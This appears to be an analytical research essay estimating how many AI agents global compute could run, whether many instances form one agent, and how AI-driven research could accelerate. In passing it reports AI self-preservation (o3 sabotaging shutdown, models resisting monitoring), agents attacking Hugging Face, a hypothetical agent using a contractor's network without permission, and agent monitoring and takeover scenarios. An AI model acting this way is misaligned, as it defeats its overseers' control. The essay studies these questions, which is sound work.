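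- 869 + 0.5B milliseconds to move the weights and the users' stored context, and
- 1.5B milliseconds to do the arithmetic.

The rack can do both at once, so the longer time determines how soon it finishes. The two times are equal at 869 users. Below that number, some of the rack's arithmetic capacity is idle, and adding users above it makes everyone wait longer without raising total output. The full theoretical model gives about 640,000 tokens a second for the rack, which Epoch AI reduced to 400,000 after comparing the model's predictions with 111 real tests.

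Long contexts reduce output much further. At the end of 2025, the world had about 48,000 racks of GB200 chips and their successor, the GB300. Together they provided roughly 40% of all AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that these racks could produce 20 billion tokens a second if each request contained 8,000 tokens. At 25,000 tokens per request, which is typical for coding agents, they could produce 6 billion tokens a second, and at 128,000 only 500 million.

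An earlier estimate, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, assumes that generation uses between 5% and 30% of a chip's rated speed. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, assumes 40% for training. If generation used only 4%, a tenth of the training rate, the hardware could run about 20,000 instances instead of 208,000. Although 4% is slightly below Epoch AI's range, it is plausible because generation slows so much from short to long contexts.

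Reinforcement learning also affects the estimate, because T should include only the time the cluster spent on the D tokens. If half of the 100 days went on reinforcement learning, the cluster processed its 30 trillion tokens in 50 days and could run twice as many instances. But reinforcement learning also teaches models to reason at length before they answer. At 50 tokens a second, an instance that writes 9,000 tokens of reasoning and a 1,000-token answer needs 200 seconds, ten times as long as one that answers directly.

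### What learning on the job would cost

An instance that trained on every token it processed would need 2N operations to process each token and another 4N to adjust the weights, for a total of 6N, or three times as many as processing alone. If the training software has to process the token again before adjusting the weights, the total is 8N, or four times as many. Self-distillation also runs a teacher over the text, which brings the total to 10N. At three to four times the computation per token, the hardware could run about 5,000 to 7,000 instances instead of 20,000.

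The full three- to fourfold increase in chip time applies only to text that an instance reads, which chips already process efficiently. Training on text that the instance writes adds proportionally less. If generation is a tenth as efficient as training, generating a token takes as long as 20N operations of training, and training on that token adds another 4N or 6N, which is 20 to 30% more. Agents read far more than they write, so a developer could save a lot of chip time by choosing which parts of a session to train on.

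Keeping everything in the context window avoids training but uses up memory. By Epoch AI's figures, Kimi K2.6 stores about 33 kilobytes per token, a tenth of what Llama 3 70B needs. The 10 million tokens from six months in a job would still take up about 330 gigabytes. Kimi K2.6 accepts only 256,000 tokens, but if it could accept 10 million, a GB200 rack with 13.4 terabytes of memory would have room for the weights and 39 instances. The rack would have to read almost all of that memory to produce one new token for each instance. Even at its rated speed, it would produce about 1,700 tokens a second in total, compared with 400,000 when contexts are short.

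Separate weights for each user also raise costs because the weights fetched for one user can't be used for anyone else, so batching no longer helps. Epoch AI's analysis of Kimi K2.6 puts the threshold for efficient batching at about 870 users per rack, well below the 2,400 outputs that Patel estimated for DeepSeek V3 in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*. The threshold falls to 130 with 25,000-token requests, because longer inputs give the chips more arithmetic to do. A firm with 130 busy agents might therefore run its own weights quite efficiently.

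Patel's hundredfold penalty for a lone user is about right. Four GB200 chips have enough memory for Kimi K2.6. In Epoch AI's calibrated model, each step of generation has a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds, which limits one user to 200 tokens a second. A small draft model that guesses several tokens ahead might raise this to 600. In a shared rack, the same four chips would produce about 22,000 tokens a second, or roughly 40 to 110 times as many. If all 20,000 instances had separate weights and throughput fell a hundredfold, only 200 could run.

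Low-rank adapters are a cheaper way to give each user something different. One layer of a model multiplies its input, x, by a large grid of weights, W. The developer leaves W alone and adds the product of two thin grids, A and B, trained for one user:

output = Wx + B(Ax).

If W has 8,192 rows and columns, it contains 67 million weights. If A has 16 rows and B has 16 columns, together they contain 262,000, about 0.4% as many. Only A and B differ, so everyone's requests can still go through W in one batch. At the same proportion, an adapter for Kimi K2.6 would take up about 2 gigabytes. Reading 870 of them for every token would slow a full rack by roughly a factor of three, far less than a factor of a hundred.

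An adapter this small can change a model's style or teach it a firm's terminology. No one knows whether it could also hold six months of experience in a job. Patel's argument about the cost of private weights applies only if it could not.

### From instances to workers

How much work the copies could do depends on their speed as well as their number. Epoch AI estimates that people think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. By that measure, an instance producing 50 tokens a second works six times as fast as a person thinks.

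Estimating from completed work gives a much lower figure than the half a million people estimated from human thinking speed. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. At 50 tokens a second, an instance would take between 33 minutes and five and a half hours to do that work, so it would run at between 0.18 and 1.8 times human speed. It can also work all 168 hours of the week, 4.2 times a full-time employee's hours. On these figures, 20,000 instances would do the work of about 15,000 to 150,000 people.

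All of this applies only to tasks the model can do, and many of those still need a person's help. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. Yet over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If somebody had to spend one hour setting, steering and checking each eight-hour task, 150,000 workers' worth of output would need nearly 19,000 people to supervise it.

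Monitoring agents for dangerous behaviour takes much less human time. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's software screens every action its internal agents take, and a separate system refers only about 50 cases a week to people. Dean estimates that a model that costs a tenth as much to run could check half of the agents' text, adding 5% to the computing bill. Neither figure includes checking the quality of the agents' work.

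### Published estimates and a real count

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many digital workers OpenAI could deploy. For serving its models, OpenAI had computing power equal to perhaps 480,000 Nvidia H100s, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. That was enough to generate about 19 trillion tokens a day with GPT-5. Dividing that total by human thinking speed gives 80 million workers, and dividing it by the number of tokens GPT-5 needs on METR's tasks gives 2.4 to 24 million. Epoch AI's combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

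Another approach divides the operations the hardware can perform each second by the number a human brain performs. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the same chips would support only about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI says this is 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its figures give a factor of about 60.

The newsletter writer Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, estimates that an H100 can do an hour of expert work in half an hour, on tasks that models can already handle. At that rate, the 4 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia had supplied by the end of 2024 could match 8 million people working at once. By January 2026, the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Those could match 30 million people working at once, or about 126 million full-time employees if the chips ran day and night. For comparison,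 the world has roughly a billion knowledge workers.

01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, estimates that the world's computing power could support only 6.8 million digital employees. It assumes that each one works 40 hours a week and that half of the capacity stays free for busy periods. One of its three methods starts from the industry's annual revenue of about $90 billion, so that method measures the work customers currently pay for, which may be far less than the hardware could do.

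Dean expects the leading AI developer to have 300,000 copies doing AI research early in 2027. They would use 6% of its computing power, since running more would leave too little for experiments. Each copy would think about 20 times as fast as a person, but the developer could choose to run fewer, faster copies or more, slower ones. On 1,000 of the specialised chips Dean imagines, it could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350. The second option makes each copy 30 times faster but cuts the total number of tokens produced per second by a factor of almost 15.

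Anthropic has published a count showing that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its main internal platform in August 2026, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* for Reuters.

| Source | Hardware | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | OpenAI's chips for serving models | 7 million workers |
| Milkweed | Nvidia's AI chips worldwide, end of 2024 | 8 million people working at any moment |
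| 01.me, March 2026 | All AI services worldwide | 6.8 million full-time workers |
| Dean, for early 2027 | 6% of one company's computing | 300,000 fast copies |
| Dean, for late 2027 | 6% of one company's computing | 600,000 in his table, about 1 million in his summary |
| Soni, August 2026 | Anthropic's main internal platform | 30,000 agents running |

The Anthropic figure is by far the smallest, but it covers only one use of the company's chips, most of which were doing other things. Prices give a rough idea of how many agents it could afford. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* reports that Peter Steinberger, creator of the open-source agent OpenClaw, ran up a bill of $1.3 million in a month for 100 coding agents. The bill came to $13,000 per agent, and would have been about $3,000 per agent if he had optimised their use. At those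 prices, 30,000 agents would cost between $1.1 billion and $4.7 billion a year. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That whole budget would pay for between 250,000 and 1.1 million such agents.

Customer prices include the supplier's profit, so Anthropic could probably run more than that. But to do so, it would have to stop training new models and serving customers. Dean's 300,000 copies would take up at least a quarter of the budget at these prices, even at normal speed, so his 6% depends on much cheaper hardware or a much larger fleet.

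### Chips, memory and power

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Epoch AI says it grew roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the total installed stock tripled in 2025.

Dean attributed the limit on production to packaging and memory, which come after the processor is made. Packaging joins the processor to its memory with dense connections, and TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, does most of it. The memory consists of stacked chips, more than half of them made by the Korean company SK Hynix. Dean expected capacity for both to double each year, but he expected harder manufacturing to limit growth in chip production to about 1.65 times a year. With chips also becoming 1.35 times as efficient each year, computing power would grow about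 2.2 times a year. After 2027, he expected a shortage of processor wafers to slow growth in chip production to 1.25 times a year.

Dean's forecast has held up fairly well so far. He projected 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI counted more than 15 million. He projected 40 million for the end of 2026 and 100 million a year later.

Running the stock of chips that Epoch AI counted in January 2026 would take over 10 gigawatts of electricity, not including cooling and other overheads. OpenAI alone went from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Dean projected 62 gigawatts worldwide by the end of 2027, with 50 of them in the United States, or about 3.5% of that country's generating capacity.

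Developers would need a few per cent of national power capacity, concentrated at particular sites. Epoch AI estimates that the data centre Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle has about 1.1 gigawatts of capacity and cost around $35 billion. At that cost per gigawatt, going from 10 to 62 gigawatts would take about $1.7 trillion. Sites of this size usually take more than a year to build and connect to the grid, so a one-year takeoff would rely mostly on hardware that companies had already ordered.

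A developer can also run more copies by moving chips from other work. OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and serving models in 2025, so it could roughly double the number of copies by stopping research and training. If its hardware also tripled during the year, it could run six times as many. Renting chips from others could add more. At the end of 2025, the five leading developers together had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, well under half of the world's total. OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million, and the world's total was only about nine times that.

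### Cheaper tokens and longer tasks

Better software can let the same chips run more copies. According to Epoch AI, the price of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen 9 to 900 times a year, depending on the level. Some of this drop comes from smaller models matching what larger ones used to do, and some from better use of the hardware. Newer chips are also better suited to running agents. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6 times.

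Developers can also use more computing for training so that each copy needs less to run. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* proposes that, within limits, using ten times as much computing for training can cut the amount needed for inference by 90%. A company that uses 1 unit for training and 100 for inference could get the same performance with 10 units for each. This helps explain OpenAI's even split between the two.

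The same exchange between training and inference produces increasing returns to hardware. In an example from Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, a developer with twice as much computing doubles the amount it uses for both. It can then run twice as many copies, each twice as efficient, so total output quadruples. The developer has to train a new model before it gets this benefit, and the exchange eventually stops working.

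So far, demand has grown faster than these gains in supply. Epoch AI expects the number of tokens that the world's chips can produce, for a fixed model and context length, to grow about 3.4-fold a year, while the number that companies process has been growing about tenfold a year. Epoch AI also calculated that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or some engineers at Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. At the longest contexts, the newest chips could supply only 500 million. Software engineering alone could therefore use up the supply before copies learned any other occupation.

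Inference use can rise quickly when a company lets its staff use as much as they find worthwhile, as OpenAI does with its researchers. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher there used more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. In October, Epoch AI reported that the researchers' total spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month. At that rate, ten more doublings would take the median to about $600,000 a day, and no plausible supply of chips could support such growth for long.

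Such spending can still be good value. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 can do a software task for $1 to $10 that would take an engineer an hour and cost $50 to $100. Harder work costs more. In one experiment at Anthropic, nine agents spent 800 hours and about $18,000 on a problem in AI safety, or $22.50 an hour. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, they closed 97% of the performance gap that the researchers had set them, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. If agents can do work worth more than they cost to run, companies will buy as many as they can get, and a shortage of chips will raise prices.

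Falling prices help the route to takeoff through learning ordinary jobs more than the route through AI research. Once a model can learn bookkeeping as well as a person, its developer only needs more copies at that level. If efficiency improves tenfold in a year and hardware triples, the developer can run 30 times as many copies. AI research needs the most capable model available, which is usually larger and thinks for longer than the one it replaces. If the new model uses ten times as much computing per task, that cancels the efficiency gain, and the developer can run only three times as many copies as a year earlier.

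## Whether many instances are one agent

Patel describes learning through deployment as producing one AI that knows every job. By the estimates above, that AI would consist of thousands or millions of instances, most of which would never communicate with each other. They might still be one agent, meaning something that pursues a fairly coherent set of goals. If a million instances shared a purpose, they could pursue it in every industry at once. Otherwise, they would be more like members of a very large profession, each with their own purpose.

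### Five candidates for "the AI"

A name like "Claude" can refer to a set of weights, one running instance, a thread of conversation and memory, a character that recurs across instances, or the whole system a company has deployed. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) cites a similar list of six, including the lineage of successive versions.

*What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), by the philosopher David Chalmers, argues that the agent is the thread. Chalmers calls language models "quasi-agents" because people can make sense of their behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to them, whether or not they have minds. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports that he rejects the weights as the agent for three reasons. The model they define is an abstract function, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no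 single set of beliefs and desires fits it. A particular machine doesn't qualify either, since successive messages in one conversation may go to servers in New York, Texas and California, and each server handles many conversations at once.

The difference between an instance and a thread matters when a company switches models in the middle of a conversation, for example from a fast model to one that reasons at length. Chalmers thinks the user is still talking to the same thread, while Beckmann and Butlin think one mind has replaced another. They cite an experiment in which Claude wrote a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Its internal representation of "rabbit" became active before it began the line, and then guided the line towards that ending. If another model took over after the words "His hunger", it would receive the words but not the plan, because a model with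 different weights can't use the first model's stored results. It would have to reread the text and make its own plan.

Another philosopher, Jonathan Birch, thinks that no individual persists in either case, because successive steps of generation share only a transcript and similar weights, which he considers too little. Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more passes between steps. At the 101st token, Llama 3 70B draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. This does not settle the question, because the same weights can rebuild all those numbers from the transcript, apart from small rounding differences. That also explains why a transcript preserves far more when the same model continues it than when a different model does.

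In work that lasts for months, the thread would include notes as well as conversation. A bookkeeping agent whose context window has been cleared fifty times still has the client's history if its notes have survived. The client would probably regard it as the same bookkeeper even if the model changed.

Beckmann and Butlin also consider how a model can drift during a conversation from its usual assistant character into one with different apparent values. They took a Qwen model that had drifted into claiming to be conscious and edited the stored results for its earlier replies, shifting them by about 15% along the direction associated with the assistant. When asked who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten without the edit, and a language model every time with it. The test covered one model and one conversation, but it suggests that a character persists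 partly through what the instance has stored.

They then describe a "model-persona" view, on which a mind is the machinery in one model that produces a given character. A million instances running the assistant character would then be one mind. This is the closest candidate to Patel's "one AI", but no instance would have information about what the others were doing.

*The Pando Problem* (Kulveit, 2025) compares AI systems to Pando, a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah that grow from a single root system. Each tree is an individual in the sense that cutting down one trunk leaves the others standing, but the whole grove is also, by some estimates, the largest organism on Earth. Kulveit argues that the right way to count individuals depends on the question.

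Agents in a deployed system can work under common direction even if they don't share the same weights. According to *Cursor Agent Swarms*, Cursor published figures in July 2026 on groups of agents it had set to write the database program SQLite from scratch. The most capable models planned and divided the work, and cheaper ones carried it out.

### Four tests and three cases

Legal scholars need a way to count AI agents because courts cannot deter an agent that they cannot identify. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine an assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection. The copies work with models from several other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because some part of the group has been using a defence contractor's network without permission.

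Arbel and colleagues would count agents by looking for coherent sets of goals. They give the example of twins, Anna and Betty. If the authorities punish Anna whenever Betty misbehaves, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, Betty's behaviour won't change. But suppose each twin is happy as long as one of them gets what she wants. Punishing only one twin then deters neither, so the law has to treat them as a single agent.

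Goals are hard to observe, and two agents may have the same goals without being able to act together. Other useful tests are whether the instances have a common origin, whether they share memories, and whether anything controls their actions jointly.

| Case | Common origin | Shared memory | Shared goals | Joint control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fresh instances with opposite tasks | Yes | Only what training left in the weights | Trained values, but not the task | No |
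| Two forks after a year in two firms | Yes | Only from before the fork | Uncertain | No |
| The forks merged into one model | Yes | Part of what each learned | One set, possibly inconsistent | Within each instance only |

Suppose a buyer and a seller each use a fresh instance of the same model to negotiate a price. The instances have opposite instructions in their context windows, and neither can read the other's. They may share a trained reluctance to lie, but they are opponents on the price, so they are two agents by the test of goals.

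Kulveit suggests an exercise that makes this seem less obvious. You hold a toothpick in each hand and make your hands fence, scoring a point for every hit. A real fight is hard to produce because you know what both hands are about to do. The two negotiators have much less information about each other, since neither has the other's instructions or reasoning. But each might predict the other's reactions by considering how it would react.

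Such predictions could produce cooperation without communication. Suppose two instances can each cooperate or refuse on some side issue. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both refuse. If only one refuses, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Let *q* be the probability that the other instance makes the same choice.

- Cooperating brings 3*q* points on average.
- Refusing brings *q* + 5(1 − *q*), or 5 − 4*q*.
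- Cooperating is better if *q* is above 5/7, or about 71%.

This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which treats an agent's choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. The reasoning fails under causal decision theory, because neither choice causes the other and refusing brings more points whatever the other instance does. Even on the evidential view, giving the instances opposite instructions could push *q* below the threshold. Cooperating on the price also offers no joint gain, since the buyer saves exactly what the seller loses.

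Suppose a developer copies one model into a hospital and a shipping company, and each copy updates its weights from its work for a year. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a similar case, in which surgeons transplant each half of a man's brain into a different body and two people wake up with his memories and character. They can't both be identical to him, because they are not identical to each other, and nothing favours one over the other. It also seems wrong to say that he has died, since he would have survived if only one of the transplants had worked. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is psychological continuity and connectedness, not identity. Both can hold between one person and two successors, and connectedness comes in degrees.

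On this view, the more useful questions are how much each fork has kept from before the split and how much the two still have in common. It is pointless to ask which one is the original. After a year, both can probably still do double-entry bookkeeping, but one has learned about insurance claims and the other about port fees.

Instances with frozen weights all run the same model, which is the simplest sense in which they are one AI. The takeoff argument requires lasting learning, and if each firm's copy learns by updating its own weights, the copies no longer share a model. If they learn only through notes, the model stays the same and only the threads diverge.

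Training for a job might also change a fork's goals. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to claim to be conscious, using 600 short question-and-answer pairs, far fewer than the exchanges a fork would have in a year at a firm. The model then expressed a desire for autonomy and negative feelings about monitoring and shutdown, though the training had not aimed at either.

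However, different experience doesn't always produce different characters. When researchers trained some models on bad medical advice and others on dangerous advice about extreme sports, the models shifted in highly correlated directions towards the same malicious character. So two forks could come to know different things and still develop the same fault.

In his 1971 paper *Personal Identity*, Parfit also considered two people fusing into one. Compatible traits could coexist. Incompatible traits might cancel out if they were equally strong; otherwise, the stronger might become weaker. If the hospital's fork had learned to pay suppliers promptly and the shipping company's fork had learned to pay as late as contracts allow, the merged model might adopt a compromise that suits neither organization. To keep both lessons, it would also have to learn when each applies.

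Merging would also disrupt unfinished work, because the merged model could not use the stored results from either fork's open sessions. It would have to reread the transcripts and might form different plans. The developer would then run the merged model as many separate instances, which would share an origin and have more knowledge in common than the forks had. But two instances given opposite instructions would be in the same position as the negotiators.

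### How much unity a takeoff needs

AI instances don't have to be one agent to be counted as labour. If 20,000 instances can do the work of 15,000 to 150,000 people, the total is the same whether they share a purpose or work for rival firms. Economists can model growth using only this total, with an allowance for duplicated effort.

Copies can pool what they learn only if their weights are similar enough to combine, or if their sessions and notes are useful to a common successor. They don't need a common purpose, so two copies that negotiate against each other could still provide lessons for the same model afterward.

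Concentrated power requires common aims and coordination. A company or government could provide both by giving every instance the same orders, but the power would then belong to whoever gave the orders. For AI systems to gain power of their own, many instances would have to adopt a common aim and act on it together. Several writers have argued that copies would be unusually good at this.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines a collective superintelligence as a large number of lesser intellects whose combined performance greatly exceeds that of any existing system across many general fields. It would do best on problems that divide into parts its members could solve in parallel and check separately. Human organisations lose much of this advantage because their members have different aims. Bostrom argues that a "copy clan", a group of nearly identical programs with a common goal, would avoid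 this problem.

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman considers emulations, the programs in Hanson's model that reproduce scanned human brains. Some groups of related copies might be willing to sacrifice individual members for the good of the group. Shulman argues that these "superorganisms" would be more capable and better coordinated than groups whose members looked after themselves, so there would be competitive pressure for them to spread. He thought they could make it easier to override human values, but could also help solve global coordination problems.

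Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a less unified society. Most emulations descend from a small number of very productive people. Copies of the same person form a clan, whose members trust each other more than they trust strangers and protect a shared reputation. But clans compete for work, and their members' lives and interests diverge after copying. In Hanson's account, a clan is more like an exceptionally close family than a single person.

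These arguments depend on the copies' goals. Arbel and colleagues call a goal "indexical" if an agent considers it achieved only when that agent achieves it. For example, a person who wants to climb Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when a friend climbs it. A thousand copies that all have the goal of patients recovering share one goal, but if each copy's goal is to treat the patient itself, they have a thousand different goals despite their identical weights. Bostrom's copy clan avoids conflict only if its goal isn't indexical.

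Shutdown tests provide some indirect evidence on whether many instances are one agent. Arbel and colleagues cite initial experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. It resisted less when the prompt referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of the model. When the prompt said that the machine held the model's only copy, resistance rose in every model that had already shown it. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. But the new wording also made the shutdown sound more dramatic, and the models may have responded to that.

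Copies that share a goal also have to keep it as they learn. Restoring a saved version of a copy would reverse any drift in its goal, but would also erase what it had learned. Shulman's superorganisms would have the same problem if their members kept learning on the job.

Arbel and colleagues propose using ownership to give AI systems the unity that a common origin doesn't. Their "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, would be a legal entity that identifiable people own and AI systems run. It could hold money and computing power and be liable for harm. The AI systems running it would have reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals, because others might waste or steal its resources. A-corps whose managers chose badly would tend to run out of money, so the survivors would act more coherently. This might work in an ordinary market, but a takeoff of a year or less would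 leave little time for badly managed A-corps to go bankrupt.

### Experiments on coordination

Several experiments have tested whether instances with the same weights can coordinate without being told how. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) gave groups of instances a naming game. In each round, two instances chose a name from a list and earned a reward if they chose the same one. Each had the results of its own recent rounds but had no information about the rest of the group. The groups still settled on common names. They also developed collective preferences for particular names when individual instances had shown none, and a committed minority could impose a new name on everyone else.

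Instances can agree more easily when none of them has to give anything up. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes had groups of twelve instances play a game in which a donor could give away some of its resources and the recipient received twice that amount. All the instances did better if everyone donated, but each did better by keeping its own resources. After each generation, the most successful half remained, and new instances saw the survivors' strategies before forming their own.

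Over ten generations, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much richer than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did better than groups of GPT-4o. Results also varied between groups of the same model that started with different random choices. Every group consisted of identical copies, so having the same weights was not enough to produce cooperation. Cooperation also depended on the model and on how the first few rounds went.

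Other experiments have measured whether agents do better on a task when they work together. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They tested 180 combinations of model, team structure and task, with similar tools and computing budgets. On financial analysis, which the agents could divide into separate questions, a team with a central coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39 to 70% worse than a single agent.

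Team structure also affected errors, which grew about 17-fold when agents worked independently with nobody checking their results, compared with about fourfold under a central coordinator. These findings support Bostrom's point about problems that divide into parts. They also give some support to Yudkowsky's doubt that many researchers working for a short time can replace a few working for a long time, although the tasks were much smaller than a research programme.

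Instances can also coordinate when their developer wants them to stay apart. METR's August 2026 report on the July incident at OpenAI found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined an effort to attack the AI company Hugging Face. The rest did not join, so their common origin did not make them all act the same way.

### Shared blind spots

Even a perfectly cooperative group of copies may be less useful than its size suggests, because its members tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a firm asks AI reviewers whether clauses in its contracts are enforceable, and each reviewer is right 80% of the time. If the reviewers make independent mistakes, their majority is right 90% of the time with three reviewers and 99% with eleven. Adding reviewers that all make the same mistakes would leave the majority right only 80% of the time.

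Now suppose the firm uses a thousand copies of one model, each also right 80% of the time. On 15% of the clauses, all the copies share a misconception and each has only a 10% chance of being right. On the other 85%, each is right about 92% of the time. The majority will be wrong on almost all the clauses affected by the misconception and right on almost all the rest, so its accuracy will be 85%. This is worse than three independent reviewers would do, and adding more copies would not help.

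Statisticians have a similar result for averages. If *n* reviewers each estimate a quantity, such as the cost of a lawsuit, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ* with each other, their average is as accurate as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent reviewers. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand copies are worth about ten independent reviewers, and so are a million. As *n* grows, the value can never exceed 1/*ρ*.

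Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) observed a limit of this kind in *Large Language Monkeys*. They had a small Llama model attempt competition mathematics problems up to 10,000 times each. The attempts differed because a model chooses each token partly at random. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 83% to 98%. But the researchers also tested choosing one answer per problem without knowing which was correct, either by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers. The extra attempts then raised the share of problems answered correctly from 40.5% to 41.4% at most.

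Copies are much more useful when their answers are easy to check. A thousand instances looking for a faster program can each try a different idea, and a test can identify the one that worked. If they are judging whether a merger is wise, there is no such test, and they may agree only because they share a mistake. Sutskever's doubts about running a million copies of one researcher apply more to choosing research directions than to searching for solutions that an experiment can confirm.

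Using models from several companies reduces shared errors but doesn't eliminate them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with about 33% if each had picked at random among three wrong answers. Errors were more alike in models from the same company, but the larger and more accurate models also tended to make the same errors when they came from different companies.

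In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel predicts that AI minds will become more diverse once they learn from different experience. He counts fewer than five prominent AI minds at present, all quite similar because they learned from roughly the same data. In the lawsuit example, reducing the correlation from 0.1 to 0.02 would make a thousand copies worth about 48 independent reviewers instead of ten. The forks might also notice faults in each other's work that identical copies would miss.

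The size of this benefit depends on what the forks learn. A fork that worked in a hospital for a year would learn about insurance claims, but it might keep a misconception about contract law that both forks acquired in pre-training. Nobody has measured how quickly errors become independent as copies of a large model work in different jobs.

Pooling what the forks learn also makes them more alike. If a developer merges all of them every night, they start each morning with the same weights and many of the same blind spots. Forks kept separate for a year may become better critics of one another, but their lessons will be harder to combine and their goals may diverge. The developer could merge most forks and keep a few separate to review the others' work, but it would have to pay for extra sets of weights, and the separate forks would miss much of what the others had learned.

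## Whether AI research by AI speeds itself up

Copies of an AI researcher that share blind spots tend to try the same ideas, so a thousand of them would do less than a thousand times the useful work of one. They could still speed up AI research, because some of their discoveries would let the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones. A software intelligence explosion would follow if these gains outpaced the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement.

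### The feedback equation

In a toy model from *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough new ideas to double the number of researchers the hardware can run. The first doubling therefore takes two months. If the second doubling requires three papers and the third requires 4.5, two researchers finish the second in 1.5 months and four finish the third in about 1.1 months. If the two doublings require six and 18 papers instead, they take 3 and 4.5 months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress still speeds up if each doubling requires less than twice as much work as the one before.

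The standard equation adapts the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of how research produces technology. In it, L is research labour, C is computing power, and A is software efficiency, defined here as the research labour that AI supplies per unit of computing power.

1. In Jones's model, the speed of progress is dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β), where δ is a constant. λ is at most 1, and is lower the more researchers duplicate each other's work. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find.
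2. Once AI does all the research, labour is computing power times efficiency, so L = CA.
3. Substituting this gives dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β).
4. Dividing by A gives the proportional growth rate, δ C^λ A^(λ−β). With C fixed, this rises as A grows if λ is greater than β.

The returns ratio, r = λ/β, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, after allowing for duplication. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Some papers instead use r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, which has the same threshold of 1 but differs at other values. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, the ratio is 1.2 and the exponent is 1.1.

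A λ of 0.6 means that ten times as many researchers make progress four times as fast. Yudkowsky doubted that ten thousand researchers could achieve as much in one year as a hundred researchers could in a hundred years. With this λ, and ignoring that ideas get harder to find, the hundred researchers would achieve about six times as much.

Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, each takes about 7% less time. If β is 1.0, r is 0.6 and each takes about 32% longer. The growth this produces in the first year depends heavily on how long the first doubling takes:

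| Time for the first doubling | First-year growth if r is 1.2 | First-year growth if r is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One month | More than ten million-fold | About 50-fold |
| Six months | 4.2-fold | 3.4-fold |

Software would probably reach some limit before it got to the ten million. But the table shows that an r above 1 doesn't guarantee a fast takeoff, and that progress can be very fast for a year without it. Eth and Davidson guess that full automation would cut the doubling time from about six months to about one month, because so many AI researchers could work at once. They calculate that even with an r of 0.7, efficiency would then grow about 30-fold in a little under a year before progress slowed.

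### Estimates of the returns ratio

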